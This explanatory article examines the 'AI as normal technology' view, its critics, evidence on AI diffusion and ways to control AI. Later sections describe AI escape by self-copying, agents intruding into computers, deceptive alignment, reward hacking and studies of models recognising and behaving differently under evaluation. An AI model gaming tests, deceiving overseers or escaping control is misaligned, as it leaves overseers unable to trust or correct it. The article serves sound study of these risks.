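# AI as normal technology: human control and the objection that AI could seize power

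## What the normal technology view claims, and what is in dispute

AI as normal technology is the view that AI is a tool people can and should keep under their control, and that it will change economies and societies over decades, as electricity and the internet did. Arvind Narayanan, a professor of computer science at Princeton University, and Sayash Kapoor, a doctoral candidate there, set out this view in an essay, *AI as Normal Technology*, which the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University published on 15 April 2025. They argue against what they call the superintelligence view, that AI may exceed human abilities so far that people could not keep it from gaining power. Two weeks earlier, Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues had published *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI systems take over AI research and soon surpass people. Readers have contrasted the two texts ever since.

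The essay's four parts explain why Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI's effects to come slowly, describe how people might control AI far more advanced than today's, go through the risks, and advise governments. In September 2025 they published a companion piece for readers who had misunderstood the essay. *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (Narayanan and Kapoor, 2025) reduces the thesis to the causal claim that a long chain of events lies between a gain in what AI can do and any effect on society, and that both benefits and risks arise when somebody deploys AI rather than when a developer builds it. People therefore have many points at which to shape the outcome. Narayanan and Kapoor also announced a book, to be finished in late 2026 and published in 2027. As of August 2026, *At a glance*, the index of their newsletter AI as Normal Technology, still listed the essay as the one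 they were expanding into the book.

### Three claims in one title

Narayanan and Kapoor's *AI as Normal Technology* describes today's AI as a normal technology, predicts that it will remain one for the foreseeable future, and recommends that people treat it as they treat other powerful general-purpose technologies. In a joint statement of November 2025, Asterisk's *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*, they and the *AI 2027* group agreed that AI will be a normal technology until "strong AGI" arrives, meaning systems that learn, adapt, work on their own and coordinate at least as well as the best humans. The two groups therefore more or less agree on the description, but they disagree about the prediction and about whether the recommendation would be enough if the prediction failed.

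In the guide, Narayanan and Kapoor stress that their thesis is as much a prescription as a prediction, and that human and political choices could still produce radically different futures, including the one in *AI 2027*. This makes the thesis harder to test. If people lost control of an AI system, a defender could always reply that people had not followed the advice.

On this view, a normal technology can have large effects, as electricity and the internet did, and those effects can be hard to predict. The guide's examples of surprises include the spread of AI companions and the harm that flattering chatbots have done to some users, while the election manipulation that many people had forecast did not materialise. Narayanan and Kapoor concede that "AI as Technology" would have been a better title in an ideal world, but they kept "normal" to distinguish their view from that of people who treat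 AI as something close to a new species.

The law professor Paul Ohm, reviewing their work for Jotwell in June 2026, thinks the label may be most useful for putting the burden of proof on those who say that AI will be unlike any earlier technology. That is a reasonable starting point, but it doesn't settle the dispute by itself, because people who hold the superintelligence view give reasons for expecting a difference, and those reasons need an answer.

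### The basic terms

The argument depends on distinctions between a few words that people use interchangeably in everyday speech. Suppose a small bakery buys an AI assistant to do its bookkeeping.

**Capability** is what an AI system can do when given a task and the means to do it. For example, the assistant can read an invoice, match it to an order and prepare the payment.

Narayanan and Kapoor define **power** as the ability to modify one's environment. The assistant has power to the extent that it can move money out of the bakery's account.

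**Granted authority** is the access, tools or decision rights that people have deliberately given to an AI system. For example, an owner might let an AI assistant pay any bill under £200 without asking. Power and granted authority usually go together, but an assistant that found the owner's bank password in an old email and used it would have power that nobody had granted.

**Deployment** means putting an AI system to real use, as opposed to training and testing it. For example, a system is deployed when it pays this month's flour bill, but is still being tested when it does a trial run on last year's invoices.

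**Misalignment** occurs when an AI system acts against the intent of its developer or user although no person meant harm. Suppose a bakery owner tells an AI assistant to make sure the bakery never pays another late fee. The assistant pays every invoice as soon as it arrives, which empties the account before payday. It followed the instruction, but the instruction did not fully express what the owner wanted. In "AI as Normal Technology," Narayanan and Kapoor distinguish misalignment from misuse, where a user has bad intentions, and from accidents, where the system does not work as designed. *Alignment* is the attempt to prevent misalignment, chiefly by training a system to act as people intend.

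**Superintelligence** has no agreed definition, which is part of the dispute. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens et al., 2025) uses the term for AI that surpasses the brightest human minds in every domain, or even the combined intelligence of humanity. A pocket calculator beats any accountant at long division, but a superintelligent bookkeeper would also beat lawyers at law and fraud investigators at spotting fraud. President Trump uses the word differently. At the United Nations in September 2026, he proposed calling frontier AI "super intelligence" instead of artificial intelligence (Sinha, 2026, *Artificial or 'Super Intelligent'?*). Frontier AI already exists, but it is contested whether superintelligence in the first sense, which is the one that matters here, can exist at all.

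Narayanan and Kapoor argue that AI cannot become more intelligent than humans, or that the idea makes no sense, depending on the definition. They say that nobody can rank species, let alone machines, on a single scale of intelligence, and that such a ranking would not explain human power anyway. Modern humans differ little in biology from their distant ancestors, but their knowledge and tools let them alter the planet's climate. Narayanan and Kapoor therefore compare an AI system with a person who also has AI to work with, and they see no useful sense in which the AI is more intelligent than that person.

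A sceptic can accept all of this and still worry. The bakery's owner does not need a theory of intelligence to be alarmed by an assistant that can empty the bakery's bank account. Narayanan and Kapoor recognise this and restate the worry without using the word "intelligence".

### From capability to power, and from power to loss of control

Their restatement is a chain with two steps:

capability → power → loss of control

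The argument that people will lose control of AI has three steps. AI systems become more and more capable, greater capability gives them greater power, and greater power leads to people losing control of them. Narayanan and Kapoor accept the first step. They write that capabilities are likely to increase indefinitely, and that it makes no difference whether those capabilities are humanlike or superhuman. That leaves two places to intervene, between capability and power and between power and loss of control.

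One approach is to block the step from capability to power, by keeping even a very capable system from acquiring enough power to cause a catastrophe. For the bakery, this means a payment limit, a second signature at the bank and a log that somebody reads. The other is to let the system have the power but block the step from power to loss of control, by making sure that it acts as people want. The owner then gives the assistant control of the whole account and trusts its training.

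According to Narayanan and Kapoor, people who hold the superintelligence view are pessimistic about stopping AI capability from turning into power, so they focus on alignment. Narayanan and Kapoor are optimistic about stopping it and would rather rely on limits outside the model. They credit alignment with making chatbots less offensive and fit to sell, but doubt that it is enough. Their main example concerns misuse. When a model writes a persuasive e-mail, the sender has the information about whether it is for marketing or fraud, and the model does not. Their boldest claim in the guide is that controlling AI without alignment is possible, does not seem particularly hard, and needs no scientific breakthrough.

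Breaking the chain at either step would be enough, so the two camps can agree on many practical measures. In their joint statement in Asterisk, they all say that alignment is unsolved, that people should treat every AI system as possibly misaligned, and that nobody should give a system enough power to cause a catastrophe if it is misaligned. Kokotajlo and his co-authors accept that controls other than alignment work for weaker systems, but they expect those controls to fail as AI becomes increasingly superhuman. Narayanan and Kapoor disagree that the controls will fail as systems improve.

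The dispute over control is separate from the better-known one about speed. Narayanan and Kapoor's economic argument is that more capable AI will not remove the barriers to diffusion, because people and firms are slow to change how they work. Their safety argument is that people can keep control of AI without solving alignment. They say the two arguments overlap little and that a reader may accept one without the other, so even good evidence of slow adoption is not by itself evidence for the safety claim.

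### What the authors do not claim

Narayanan and Kapoor present their essay as a statement of a worldview rather than a defence of a proposition, and they do not answer objections point by point. They describe what they take to be the median outcome and attach no probabilities to it. People who fear a loss of control are mostly talking about the bad end of the range, so someone could agree with this account of the median and still put the chance of disaster at one in ten. Narayanan and Kapoor would object to that number because they hold that such estimates have no foundation, since there is neither a record of similar past events to count nor a precise model to calculate from.

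Narayanan and Kapoor also do not say that the risk of catastrophic misalignment is zero. They call it "speculative", meaning that the real risk may be zero and that research can help show whether it is. They compare it to the asteroid YR4, which astronomers once gave about a 2% chance of hitting the earth in 2032. If nobody intervened, the asteroid was already certain either to hit or to miss, and further measurement settled which. They contrast catastrophic misalignment with nuclear war, where more observation would not remove the uncertainty.

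Narayanan and Kapoor also reject "fast takeoff", the idea that AI could leap far beyond human ability in a short time, usually by improving its own design. They therefore see no need to describe a world beyond the one in the essay, where AI is already much more advanced than it is now. Scott Alexander and his *AI 2027* co-authors consider this the central disagreement. They write in AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* that they expect AI to enter a loop of self-improvement within two to ten years, and that the resulting models would make their opponents' judgements about what AI cannot do irrelevant. Narayanan and Kapoor answer that the limits on building and deploying powerful AI lie outside the systems, so a better technical design would not remove them. Yet they admit in a footnote to the guide that their whole thesis may be wrong, that this is more likely if AI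 does achieve recursive self-improvement, and that if they are wrong they will probably be wrong wholesale. In the joint statement, they accept that the normal technology view will have failed or stopped being useful if somebody develops and deploys strong AGI within the decade.

The essay does not cover military AI, because that involves classified capabilities and has its own dynamics. This is a large exclusion, since commanders who fear a faster enemy have stronger reasons than most people to hand decisions to machines, and some of the most alarming forecasts are about war.

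### Other positions

A contrast between two views tends to hide the camp that makes the forecasts about war. Amadori and colleagues sort expert opinion into three doctrines. Adherents of the *dominance* doctrine expect the first state or company with sufficiently advanced AI to gain overwhelming power over everyone else. Adherents of the *extinction* doctrine expect humanity to lose control of superintelligent AI and either die out or fall permanently under its control. Adherents of the *replacement* doctrine expect AI to take over many human tasks while separate states, labour and capital all survive.

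People who expect dominance and people who expect extinction both think that superintelligence would be immensely powerful, and that nobody could control it without first solving alignment or something like it. Both groups therefore hold what Narayanan and Kapoor call the superintelligence view. They disagree about the chain's second step, from power to loss of control, because the first group expects the makers of superintelligence to find a solution in time and the second does not.

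Amadori and colleagues do not mention Narayanan and Kapoor, whose position is closest to replacement but fits it poorly. Proponents of replacement typically expect slow progress in AI itself. Narayanan and Kapoor's argument does not depend on slow progress, and they were puzzled when disappointment with OpenAI's GPT-5 in 2025 seemed to win them converts. They also expect people to keep working, with more and more of their jobs consisting of specifying tasks for AI and controlling it.

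The classification has porous boundaries, as its authors acknowledge, and they cite Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, under all three headings. They also take a side in the debate. They work at ControlAI and Conjecture, two organisations that warn of extinction from AI, and they describe people who treat AI as a standard technological race as "heedless or even dismissive" of ambitions to build superintelligence.

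### Given or taken

Amadori and colleagues also list ways experts think people could lose control of AI. People might come to rely on AI systems and gradually hand over decisions to them. A system might manipulate people into giving it more power. Or it might escape, for instance by copying itself onto hardware that it controls. Escape differs from the other two because nobody decides to give the system power.

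Narayanan and Kapoor mostly discuss cases in which people give AI systems power. They write that a system would have to prove reliable in less critical work long before anyone gave it access to consequential decisions, and that one that took its instructions too literally would fail there. They also mention an agent that "escapes" from an obscure company and copies itself. They treat this as a case of misalignment, against which they rely mainly on downstream defences, which are protections outside the AI model such as secure software, access controls and financial checks. The safety claim depends on whether those defences would hold against a very capable system. The dispute is over whether an AI system could take the power to do great harm or would have to be given it by people.

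## Why the spread of AI is expected to be slow

People can give AI systems power only as fast as they put those systems to use. Narayanan and Kapoor expect widespread use to take decades, however fast the models improve, because most of the delay comes after a developer finishes a model.

### Four stages and what slows them

"AI as Normal Technology" divides the path from a new AI method to its everyday use into four stages. *Invention* is the development of new AI methods, such as the large language models behind chatbots. *Innovation* is the development of products that use those methods. *Adoption* is the decision of a person, team or firm to use a product. *Diffusion* is the wider social process through which use spreads, and it can require new company structures, laws and social norms. In an example from Paul Ohm's review for Jotwell, building the next version of a language model is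 invention, using it to power a better legal research tool is innovation, and persuading large numbers of law firms to use the tool is diffusion.

Narayanan and Kapoor see limits on how fast AI invention can go, but they say their case would hold even if something sped it up without limit. The number of AI papers doubles in less than two years, but they doubt that progress keeps pace, because researchers crowd around popular ideas and ignored neural networks for decades. They cite Johan Chu and James Evans, who analysed more than a billion citations in 241 subjects and found that new ideas have more trouble breaking through in fields that publish more.

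Innovation is slow because a system can be impressively capable and still be too unreliable to sell. Narayanan and Kapoor call this the capability-reliability gap. Suppose the bakery's assistant pays 98 invoices out of 100 correctly. That looks good in a demonstration, but the owner has to check all 100 to find the two mistakes. Test scores don't show this problem. GPT-4 reportedly scored in the top 10% on the American bar exam, but the exam mostly tests knowledge of the law, and the parts of legal work that call for judgement are hard to mark. According to the index of AI as Normal Technology, Narayanan, Kapoor and Stephan Rabanser published a paper in February 2026 in which they try to quantify the gap.

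As an example of a serious error, "AI as Normal Technology" describes a tool that the company Epic sold to hospitals to predict sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The tool seemed accurate in Epic's tests, but in hospitals it missed two thirds of cases and overwhelmed doctors with false alarms. It had learned to rely partly on whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics for sepsis, so in testing it was partly using diagnoses that doctors had already made.

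Employees also know a great deal that nobody has written down, so an AI system can't learn it by reading. A new baker, for example, learns from colleagues that one supplier always sends its invoice twice. Developers therefore have to learn from how AI is used in each sector, and for complex tasks perhaps in each organisation, but privacy concerns limit what organisations will share.

Adoption and diffusion add further delays, because people need time to change their habits and to learn where a product goes wrong. Institutions adopt new technology even more slowly where errors do serious harm. Narayanan and Kapoor had earlier collected about 50 uses of software that predicts how individuals will behave, for instance to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend or a child will be maltreated. Most used simple statistical methods that are decades old, and none used the modern methods behind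 chatbots. Narayanan and Kapoor think safety is a major reason, but cost or inertia could produce the same pattern, and they say the lag needs more empirical work.

Some of these limits are legal, such as the US Food and Drug Administration's supervision of medical devices and the EU AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems. Legal limits last only as long as governments keep them, which is one reason the normal technology view is partly a recommendation. Laws can also hold back changes that almost everyone wants. In their later guide, Narayanan and Kapoor give the example of air traffic control, which still runs on mid-20th-century technology despite the enormous cost of not modernising it.

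### Electric factories and self-driving cars

The essay's main historical case is the electrification of factories, which Narayanan and Kapoor take from the work of Paul A. David. For nearly 40 years after Thomas Edison opened his first central generating station, electric dynamos were "everywhere but in the productivity statistics". Installing electric power did not make factories much more efficient until owners redesigned the whole layout around production lines. Owners also had to reorganise the work itself, which they could learn to do only by experiment, and to hire and train people differently because workers now had more autonomy.

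The bakery has the same problem on a smaller scale. An assistant that reads invoices saves little time if the owner still prints each invoice, signs it and puts it in a folder. To save much time, the bakery has to give up the paper, and then the accountant has to change her habits too.

David's history explains a 40-year delay, but it is weaker evidence about how long the next one will last, because factory owners had to change their buildings, while firms adopting AI mostly have to change their procedures. Narayanan and Kapoor concede that instant access to new AI products has probably sped up diffusion slightly, but they maintain that access was only one of the steps and that the slow ones remain.

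"AI as Normal Technology" illustrates slow innovation by comparing self-driving cars with AlphaZero, a program that taught itself chess. AlphaZero started with little more than a description of the game and enough computing power. It played against itself, learned from the results, and within hours could beat any human. Self-driving cars have improved through a similar loop, in which better software lets a car drive in more realistic conditions and the driving produces better data for improving the software. But this took more than two decades because driving mistakes, unlike lost chess games, can kill people, so developers could make each round of driving only somewhat more ambitious than the last.

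AI should therefore advance quickly on tasks that a computer can simulate and where errors have minor consequences, and slowly on tasks where neither is true. This argument concerns learning by trial and error in the real world, so it would apply less to a system that could already do a task from its general training and needed little practice on the job.

### Counting users or counting hours

People who think AI is spreading unusually fast usually point to its number of users. One widely reported study found that in August 2024, within two years of the first mass-market product, 40% of US adults were using generative AI, which produces text, images or code on request. Personal computers had reached only 20% within three years.

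Narayanan and Kapoor draw a different conclusion from the same study. Most of these people used AI infrequently, so it took up only 0.5% to 3.5% of work hours and raised labour productivity by 0.125 to 0.875 percentage points. (The two ranges imply that an hour of work with AI was about a quarter more productive.) They want to count hours because economic effects come from changes in how people work. Counting users would treat a bakery whose owner once asked a chatbot for a scone recipe the same as a bakery that does all its accounts with AI. A personal computer also cost far more than access to a chatbot, so directly comparing how fast the two spread is misleading. Narayanan and Kapoor think it quite possible that generative AI has spread much more slowly than the PC did, but they don't estimate how many hours early PC owners spent at their machines, which they would need to establish this.

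Narayanan and Kapoor's guide reports that almost a year after OpenAI released "thinking" models, which reason at length before answering, fewer than 1% of ChatGPT's users used one on any given day. They report that use rose dramatically after OpenAI launched GPT-5 in August 2025 and ChatGPT began to choose the type of model automatically. Much of the slow uptake was due to an awkward menu, which a developer could fix in a single release, rather than to users being slow to change their habits.

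"AI as Normal Technology" makes a stronger argument against a popular chart of how fast ChatGPT reached 100 million users, which took about two months. The chart compares ChatGPT with services that had reasons to start slowly. Social networks are of little use until other people join, and Spotify at first admitted people only by invitation. Two months is also too short for anyone to have reorganised their work around ChatGPT. The paper adds that ChatGPT apparently took another year to go from 100 million to 200 million users. That slowdown did not last, and the number of users has since grown several times over.

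Statistics about AI use in risky professions also need careful reading. The American Medical Association reported that a majority of doctors use AI, but it counted software that types up dictated notes. About 12% of doctors said in 2024 that they had asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis, up from 11% the year before. Like the study of US adults, this survey relies on people's own reports of their use.

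*AI is Not Normal Technology*, a 2026 essay, argues that such surveys of adults undercount AI use because they leave out companies that connect AI directly to their own software, and probably miss the heaviest individual users too. The objection is fair, and it matters more as AI agents do more of the work. Agents carry out long tasks with little supervision, so one that runs all night adds nothing to the number of people using AI and little to the hours they spend using it.

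People who look at the same numbers disagree sharply about how fast AI is spreading. Narayanan and Kapoor first attributed the sense of unprecedented speed to a bias, the tendency to feel that current changes are bigger than those people have already absorbed. They later decided that this explanation was mostly wrong. Someone who heard about the internet in the 1990s might have waited years for computers to become cheap, and would have had some practice at work or at a friend's house in the meantime. A new AI feature reaches everyone at once, so people constantly have to decide whether to use it, even if they usually decide not to.

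*GenAI as Normal Technology Adoption* (2026), by a scholar of technology studies who writes as How to Think About Technology, calls the pattern so far "totally normal". Drawing on sociologists such as Everett Rogers, he says that a few early adopters show what a tool can do, others try it, and most people wait until its usefulness is obvious. Hype encourages people to experiment, but they keep only what works for them. He notes an exception when managers force a tool on their staff, since it is then really the managers who have adopted it. This account would describe AI well for as long as AI remains a tool that people can choose to use or stop using.

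### The test case of software

One would expect the argument that AI will spread slowly to fail first in software engineering, where AI is most capable, engineers have adopted it exceptionally fast, and few regulations stand in the way. If capability were enough to transform an industry, it should have transformed software engineering.

*Why AI hasn’t replaced software engineers, and won’t* (Narayanan and Kapoor, 2026) divides software engineering into three layers, which it calls the "decide-execute-deliver sandwich". Engineers decide what to build, execute the plan by designing and writing the code, and deliver the result, which includes testing it, maintaining it and answering for it. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that AI has shrunk the middle layer and left the outer two largely unchanged. Writing code was only ever part of the job. A 2019 review of earlier studies found that it took between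 9% and 61% of developers' time, depending on the study.

Their best evidence is a study of 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code. AI agents led to an eightfold increase in lines of code but only 30% more releases (finished versions that users can install). This is what one would expect if something other than writing code limited the work. But lines of code are a poor measure of output, and an agent may simply write longer programs. An increase of 30% is also a large gain if the extra releases are as good as the old ones, and few industries have gained as much from a single tool so quickly.

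AI has affected jobs less than the headlines suggest. Economists at the Federal Reserve found that employment of software engineers in the US is still growing, but about 3 percentage points a year more slowly than it would have without AI. Companies that blame AI for layoffs often have other reasons. In a survey of more than 1,000 executives, 21% had made large cuts in anticipation of AI, while only 2% had made large cuts because of AI they had already deployed. New York State asks companies that announce mass layoffs to tick a box if AI was a cause. None of the more than 160 companies that filed notices in the first year ticked it, and by late May 2026 one had, the coffee company Nespresso. The New York figures are self-reported, and companies may have reasons to keep quiet about AI on an official form and to boast about it to shareholders.

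Company claims about AI-written code are self-reported too, and only the companies can count it. The head of Snap, which owns Snapchat, said that AI generated 65% of the company's new code when he announced about 1,000 layoffs in April 2026. Narayanan and Kapoor observe that an activist investor had been demanding cuts. *AI is Not Normal Technology* reports that Claude Code, the coding agent sold by the AI company Anthropic, wrote about 90% of its own code. Even if the figures are exact, they measure only the writing of code, and a firm could reach 100% without needing fewer engineers.

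They do suggest that AI companies are ahead of everyone else, which is a difficulty for a theory that depends on institutions being slow. An AI company invents the model, builds the product and is its own first customer. Its engineers know the tool's weaknesses, and they can reorganise their own work without waiting for a regulator or a supplier. The four stages that take a hospital many years can overlap within one company. If that company uses AI to build better AI, slow adoption in hospitals does not hold it back. Narayanan and Kapoor reply in the original essay that AI development already relies heavily on AI, and that it will more likely be automated gradually than all at once.

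The outer layers of the sandwich, "decide" and "deliver", are less certain to keep resisting AI than the essay on software engineers implies. Narayanan and Kapoor write that these layers resist AI for reasons other than limits on its capability. Yet one reason they give for careful checking is that today's AI is so unreliable that skipping it would threaten a company's survival, and unreliability is a limit on capability. They also say that if the technical barriers disappear, societies can still choose to keep people accountable through norms, law and policy. That may well be right, but it is advice rather than a forecast, and the GitHub figures can't show whether anyone will follow it.

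### Whether electricity is the right comparison

All of this assumes that AI belongs in the same group as electricity and the PC. *AI is Not Normal Technology* disputes this. According to the paper, Narayanan and Kapoor move from the claim that AI's effects arrive gradually to the claim that AI is continuous with past technologies, and then to the claim that it is normal. The paper accepts the first claim but rejects the other two, because slow adoption tells us more about the institutions adopting AI than about AI itself or what the world will look like in 50 years. It even grants that Narayanan and Kapoor are probably closer to right than wrong about the labour market of 2035.

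The critic gives two reasons for treating AI as different from earlier general-purpose technologies. The first is that those technologies gave people better tools for acting on the world with their minds, while AI imitates the mind itself. The second is that, although past predictions of a radical break have mostly been wrong, someone who always reasoned from that record could never accept that any change was larger than the ones before.

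*Is AI as normal technology a misnomer*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, applies the objection to work. When machines replaced muscle in the Industrial Revolution, people moved to jobs that used their brains. Narayanan has described a future in which chief executives hand many of their major decisions to AI, and the post asks what people would move to then. The Knight First Amendment Institute essay gives a partial answer. Once a machine can do a task, the price of that task falls and people turn to tasks that machines can't yet do, including directing AI. This has happened before, but it can continue only if there are always tasks that people do better or that other people want a person to do.

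A reader who replied to the post recalled Narayanan saying in an interview that he would significantly change his view if a fairly general-purpose personal assistant worked "out of the box" in 2025 or 2026, meaning without a developer adapting it to each task. That commitment would make the dispute easier to settle, though people can still disagree about how close today's agents come to such an assistant, because "fairly general-purpose" is vague.

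The objection is a weaker challenge to the forecast of slow economic change than it first appears. The delays in adopting electricity came mostly from people and organisations, which have not changed much. The critic prefers to compare AI with social media, search and the smartphone, which took off in years. Individuals could start using those products without anyone redesigning a workplace, so they are a good guide to how fast people will try chatbots but not to how fast a hospital will reorganise around AI. The comparison with electricity would fail if an AI system could do the reorganising itself, as a dynamo could not, by working out a firm's unwritten rules, redesigning its procedures and taking responsibility for the outcome.

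### Economic effects and danger

For many risks, Narayanan and Kapoor are right that harm, like benefit, comes with deployment. Epic's tool, for example, could mislead only the doctors who used it, and the number of patients it affected depended on how many hospitals bought it.

The risk that AI could take power is different because it might need only one system, which would not have to be widely used or even on sale. In 2026 AI agents got into other organisations' computers while the agents' developers were still testing them, when an adoption survey would have counted no users. Whether AI takes up 1% or 30% of the nation's work hours does not affect what a single very capable system could do with access it had obtained for itself. Similarly, one person with a dangerous plan could misuse AI without anybody else adopting it.

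Slow diffusion helps protect people from the dangers of AI systems that institutions choose to adopt. A hospital that takes ten years to trust AI with prescriptions has ten years to notice its mistakes, and the same caution limits how much authority anyone grants to a system that might be misaligned. Slow diffusion offers much less protection against unauthorised access. Banks and power companies run on networked computers whether or not they have adopted AI, so a system that could break into those computers would not need their managers to adopt anything. Slowness could even increase this risk, because a hospital that takes years to adopt useful software may take as long to adopt better security, and an AI system could try to break in before then.

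## Why people are expected to decide how much authority AI gets

Institutional caution protects people only if an institution has to approve an AI system before it can do serious harm. Narayanan and Kapoor expect this to remain true. In Parts II and III of their essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, they describe how organisations extend a system's authority step by step and how people can keep control afterwards.

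### The robot that fetches paperclips

"AI as Normal Technology" responds to a well-known thought experiment, the paperclip maximiser. Someone gives an AI the goal of making as many paperclips as possible. The AI takes the goal literally, works out that power and resources would help, and eventually takes everything, including what people need to survive.

Narayanan and Kapoor reply with the example of a simpler machine, a robot whose owner tells it to get paperclips from the store as quickly as possible. A robot that took this literally might ignore traffic laws or steal the paperclips. Its owner would switch it off at once and have it redesigned. Nobody would put it in charge of a factory, because the errand would already have revealed its fault.

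Narayanan and Kapoor do not number their premises, but they need five:

1. An AI system can cause a catastrophe only if it has access to consequential decisions.
2. Organisations give a system that access only after it has worked reliably where less is at stake.
3. A system that misreads commands or lacks common sense will fail at that earlier stage.
4. Deception by an AI system is an engineering problem, which developers can catch by testing before release and monitoring afterwards.
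5. Market forces and regulation punish companies that control their AI poorly.

The argument needs the premise about deception because the trip to the shop catches only one kind of bad robot. Suppose training left a robot inclined to steal, but also able to work out that its owner would switch it off for stealing. It would pay for what it took from the shop until it had the keys to the warehouse, and then it would steal. This is deceptive alignment, which means behaving well while tested or weak, and harmfully once powerful enough.

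People who hold the superintelligence view expect a superintelligent system to defeat any attempt to detect its deception. Narayanan and Kapoor call deception "a mere engineering problem", though an important one. Developers already test for it, they can look inside a model in a way that employers can't look inside an employee, and better AI improves detection as well as deception.

### Between full trust and a signature on everything

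Narayanan and Kapoor think discussions of control focus too much on two extremes. One is to train a model well and then leave the safety decisions to it. The other is to have a person approve every action. They expect this second approach to fail in most settings because it removes most of the benefit of automation. Either the reviewer starts approving actions without checking them, or a less careful competitor wins the business. The bakery owner might read the first 50 payments the assistant proposed and approve the next 500 without reading them.

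Many useful controls lie between these extremes, and engineers have used some of them for decades. *Auditing* means checking how well a system does its job, before deployment and at intervals afterwards. For example, the bakery's accountant could check a sample of last month's payments. *Monitoring* means watching the system while it runs, so that a person can step in when something looks wrong, such as a payment to a supplier nobody has heard of. *Least privilege*, a principle from computer security, means giving each person or program only the access it needs, so an assistant that pays suppliers would not have access to the payroll.

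Some controls limit the damage once something has gone wrong. A *fail-safe* puts a malfunctioning system into a safe state. For example, an assistant that loses its connection to the bank would stop making payments rather than risk making them twice. A *circuit breaker* stops operations when they cross a limit people set in advance, such as £2,000 of payments in a day. Regulators put circuit breakers on share trading after the Flash Crash of 2010, a sudden collapse in prices that many people blame partly on automated trading. Designers can also make *actions reversible*, for instance by holding each payment for a day before the money leaves the account.

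AI safety researchers have added newer methods, such as having a second language model judge each action the first proposes, training a system to recognize when to refer a decision to a person, and using simple, dependable AI systems to oversee more capable ones. Narayanan and Kapoor expect controlling AI to fill people's jobs, and they compare this work to that of today's factory workers, who supervise and program machines that do what earlier workers did by hand.

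These controls depend on one another. Chin, Chiodo and colleagues (2026), in *Reframing AI Loss of Control*, define control as the ability to set goals that one could plausibly reach and to reach them reliably. This takes a working loop of sensing, deciding and intervening, as well as enough capacity to deal with whatever gets in the way. People use auditing and monitoring to sense problems, and circuit breakers and reversals to intervene. If the bakery's owner reads the log once a month, the one-day hold on payments is useless, because the money has gone by the time she finds a bad payment.

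Chin and colleagues also treat control as a matter of degree and level. The owner can lose control over the order in which the assistant pays her bills and still control whether the bakery stays solvent. This helps Narayanan and Kapoor, whose argument requires only that people keep control at the levels that matter most. But Chin and colleagues conclude that people can lose control through AI far below superintelligence, even if no AI gains control. They count a disruption that leaves people unable to reach their goals as a loss of control.

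### A good record in small things

AI can cause great harm without control over any consequential decision. Suppose 10,000 bakeries use the same assistant and each lets it pay any bill under £200 without asking. No single payment matters much, but a shared fault could send nearly £2 million to the wrong place in an afternoon. Narayanan and Kapoor describe a similar case, in which an AI agent that controls almost every consumer device causes a catastrophic loss of data. They see this as a problem of concentrated power and propose decentralisation. Decentralisation is sensible, but the trial period would not bring it about, because each owner judges the stakes only in her own shop.

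The premise that organisations give AI more access only after it has worked reliably fits the evidence of slow adoption in hospitals and other places where errors do serious harm. It is less clear how much a good record proves. Suppose the assistant has paid 300 bills without a mistake. If its true error rate were 1%, this would happen only about one time in 20, so the owner can be fairly confident that the rate is lower, but only for similar bills. If she raises the limit from £200 to £20,000, the assistant will meet complicated contracts and fraudsters who try harder, and its record on small bills is little evidence of how it will handle either.

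Narayanan and Kapoor give an example of this problem, though they use it to explain why companies are cautious. An early version of Microsoft's Bing chatbot, known as Sydney, behaved erratically in long conversations. Its developers evidently hadn't expected anyone to exchange more than a few messages with it. The testers missed this behavior because they had tried a narrower range of situations than the public did, not because of any deception.

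The claim that systems that misread commands will fail early is convincing for the literal-minded robot, because theft is easy to notice, but less so for mistakes that do no harm until a system has more power. The assistant that pays every invoice on arrival to avoid late fees seems to do its job well while the bakery has plenty of cash, and its misreading of the instruction shows only when cash runs short.

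Narayanan and Kapoor discuss a related flaw in systems that learn by trial and error to maximise a single score. A program trained to race boats in a video game learned to circle the same targets indefinitely because this earned more points than finishing the race. Narayanan and Kapoor expect agents built this way to be more ineffective than dangerous in open-ended settings. That is probably right about the boat-racing program, since nobody would use one that doesn't finish races, but flaws that leave a system useful can survive a trial period.

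People can also behave well for years in order to be trusted, as an embezzler may. This is why banks require a second signature even from staff with 20 years of good service. Narayanan and Kapoor similarly say that existing controls, from financial checks to safety regulations, add layers of protection against misalignment. A good record therefore does not have to be a perfect predictor, provided that organisations keep the other controls in place after giving a system more authority.

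### When an AI system recognises the test

Testing can rule out deception only if a system behaves in the test as it would in use. Models are getting better at telling the two apart, an ability that researchers call *evaluation awareness*. In September 2025 OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI models for deceptive behaviour, reported that how often a model showed awareness of being tested rose from 2% to 20.6% in one training run. Anthropic reported a rise from 20% to 80% over the training of Claude Sonnet 4.5, according to *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026). Anthropic counted only the cases in which the model mentioned the test, so the true rates could be higher.

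Li and colleagues measured the ability directly. They gave 12 models 746 transcripts, 413 from tests and 333 from real use, and asked which were which. Their main measure is the chance that a model rates a randomly chosen test transcript as more test-like than a randomly chosen real one. Guessing would score 0.5 and perfect judgement 1. The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89, and the newest model from each of the three big American developers did better than its predecessors. Li and colleagues tested only what models can do when asked. They did not study how often models consider the question unprompted, and a model might never do so.

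The work by OpenAI and Apollo Research comes closer to showing that awareness changes behaviour. *The Evaluation Differential* (Vishwarupe, Shadbolt and colleagues, 2026) describes its main experiment, in which covert behaviour increased when researchers suppressed a model's reasoning about its situation and decreased when they inserted reasoning about being tested. The researchers had also trained models not to scheme, which reduced covert behaviour but made the models more aware of their situation. Some of the improvement may therefore have come from models recognising the tests.

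Vishwarupe and colleagues express the problem as a formula. If P_T is how often a system misbehaves in tests and P_D is how often it misbehaves in deployment, then the evaluation differential is

ED = P_T − P_D

In their invented example, a company is willing to accept misbehaviour in up to 10% of real cases, and it measures a rate of 5% in its tests. If the system misbehaves 20 percentage points less often when a situation looks like a test, ED is −20 points and the real rate is 5 + 20 = 25%. The company would therefore approve a system that exceeds the company's limit. Running the same tests more often would not help, since each run would have the same bias. The company has to compare how the system behaves when a situation looks like a test with how it behaves when a situation looks like ordinary use.

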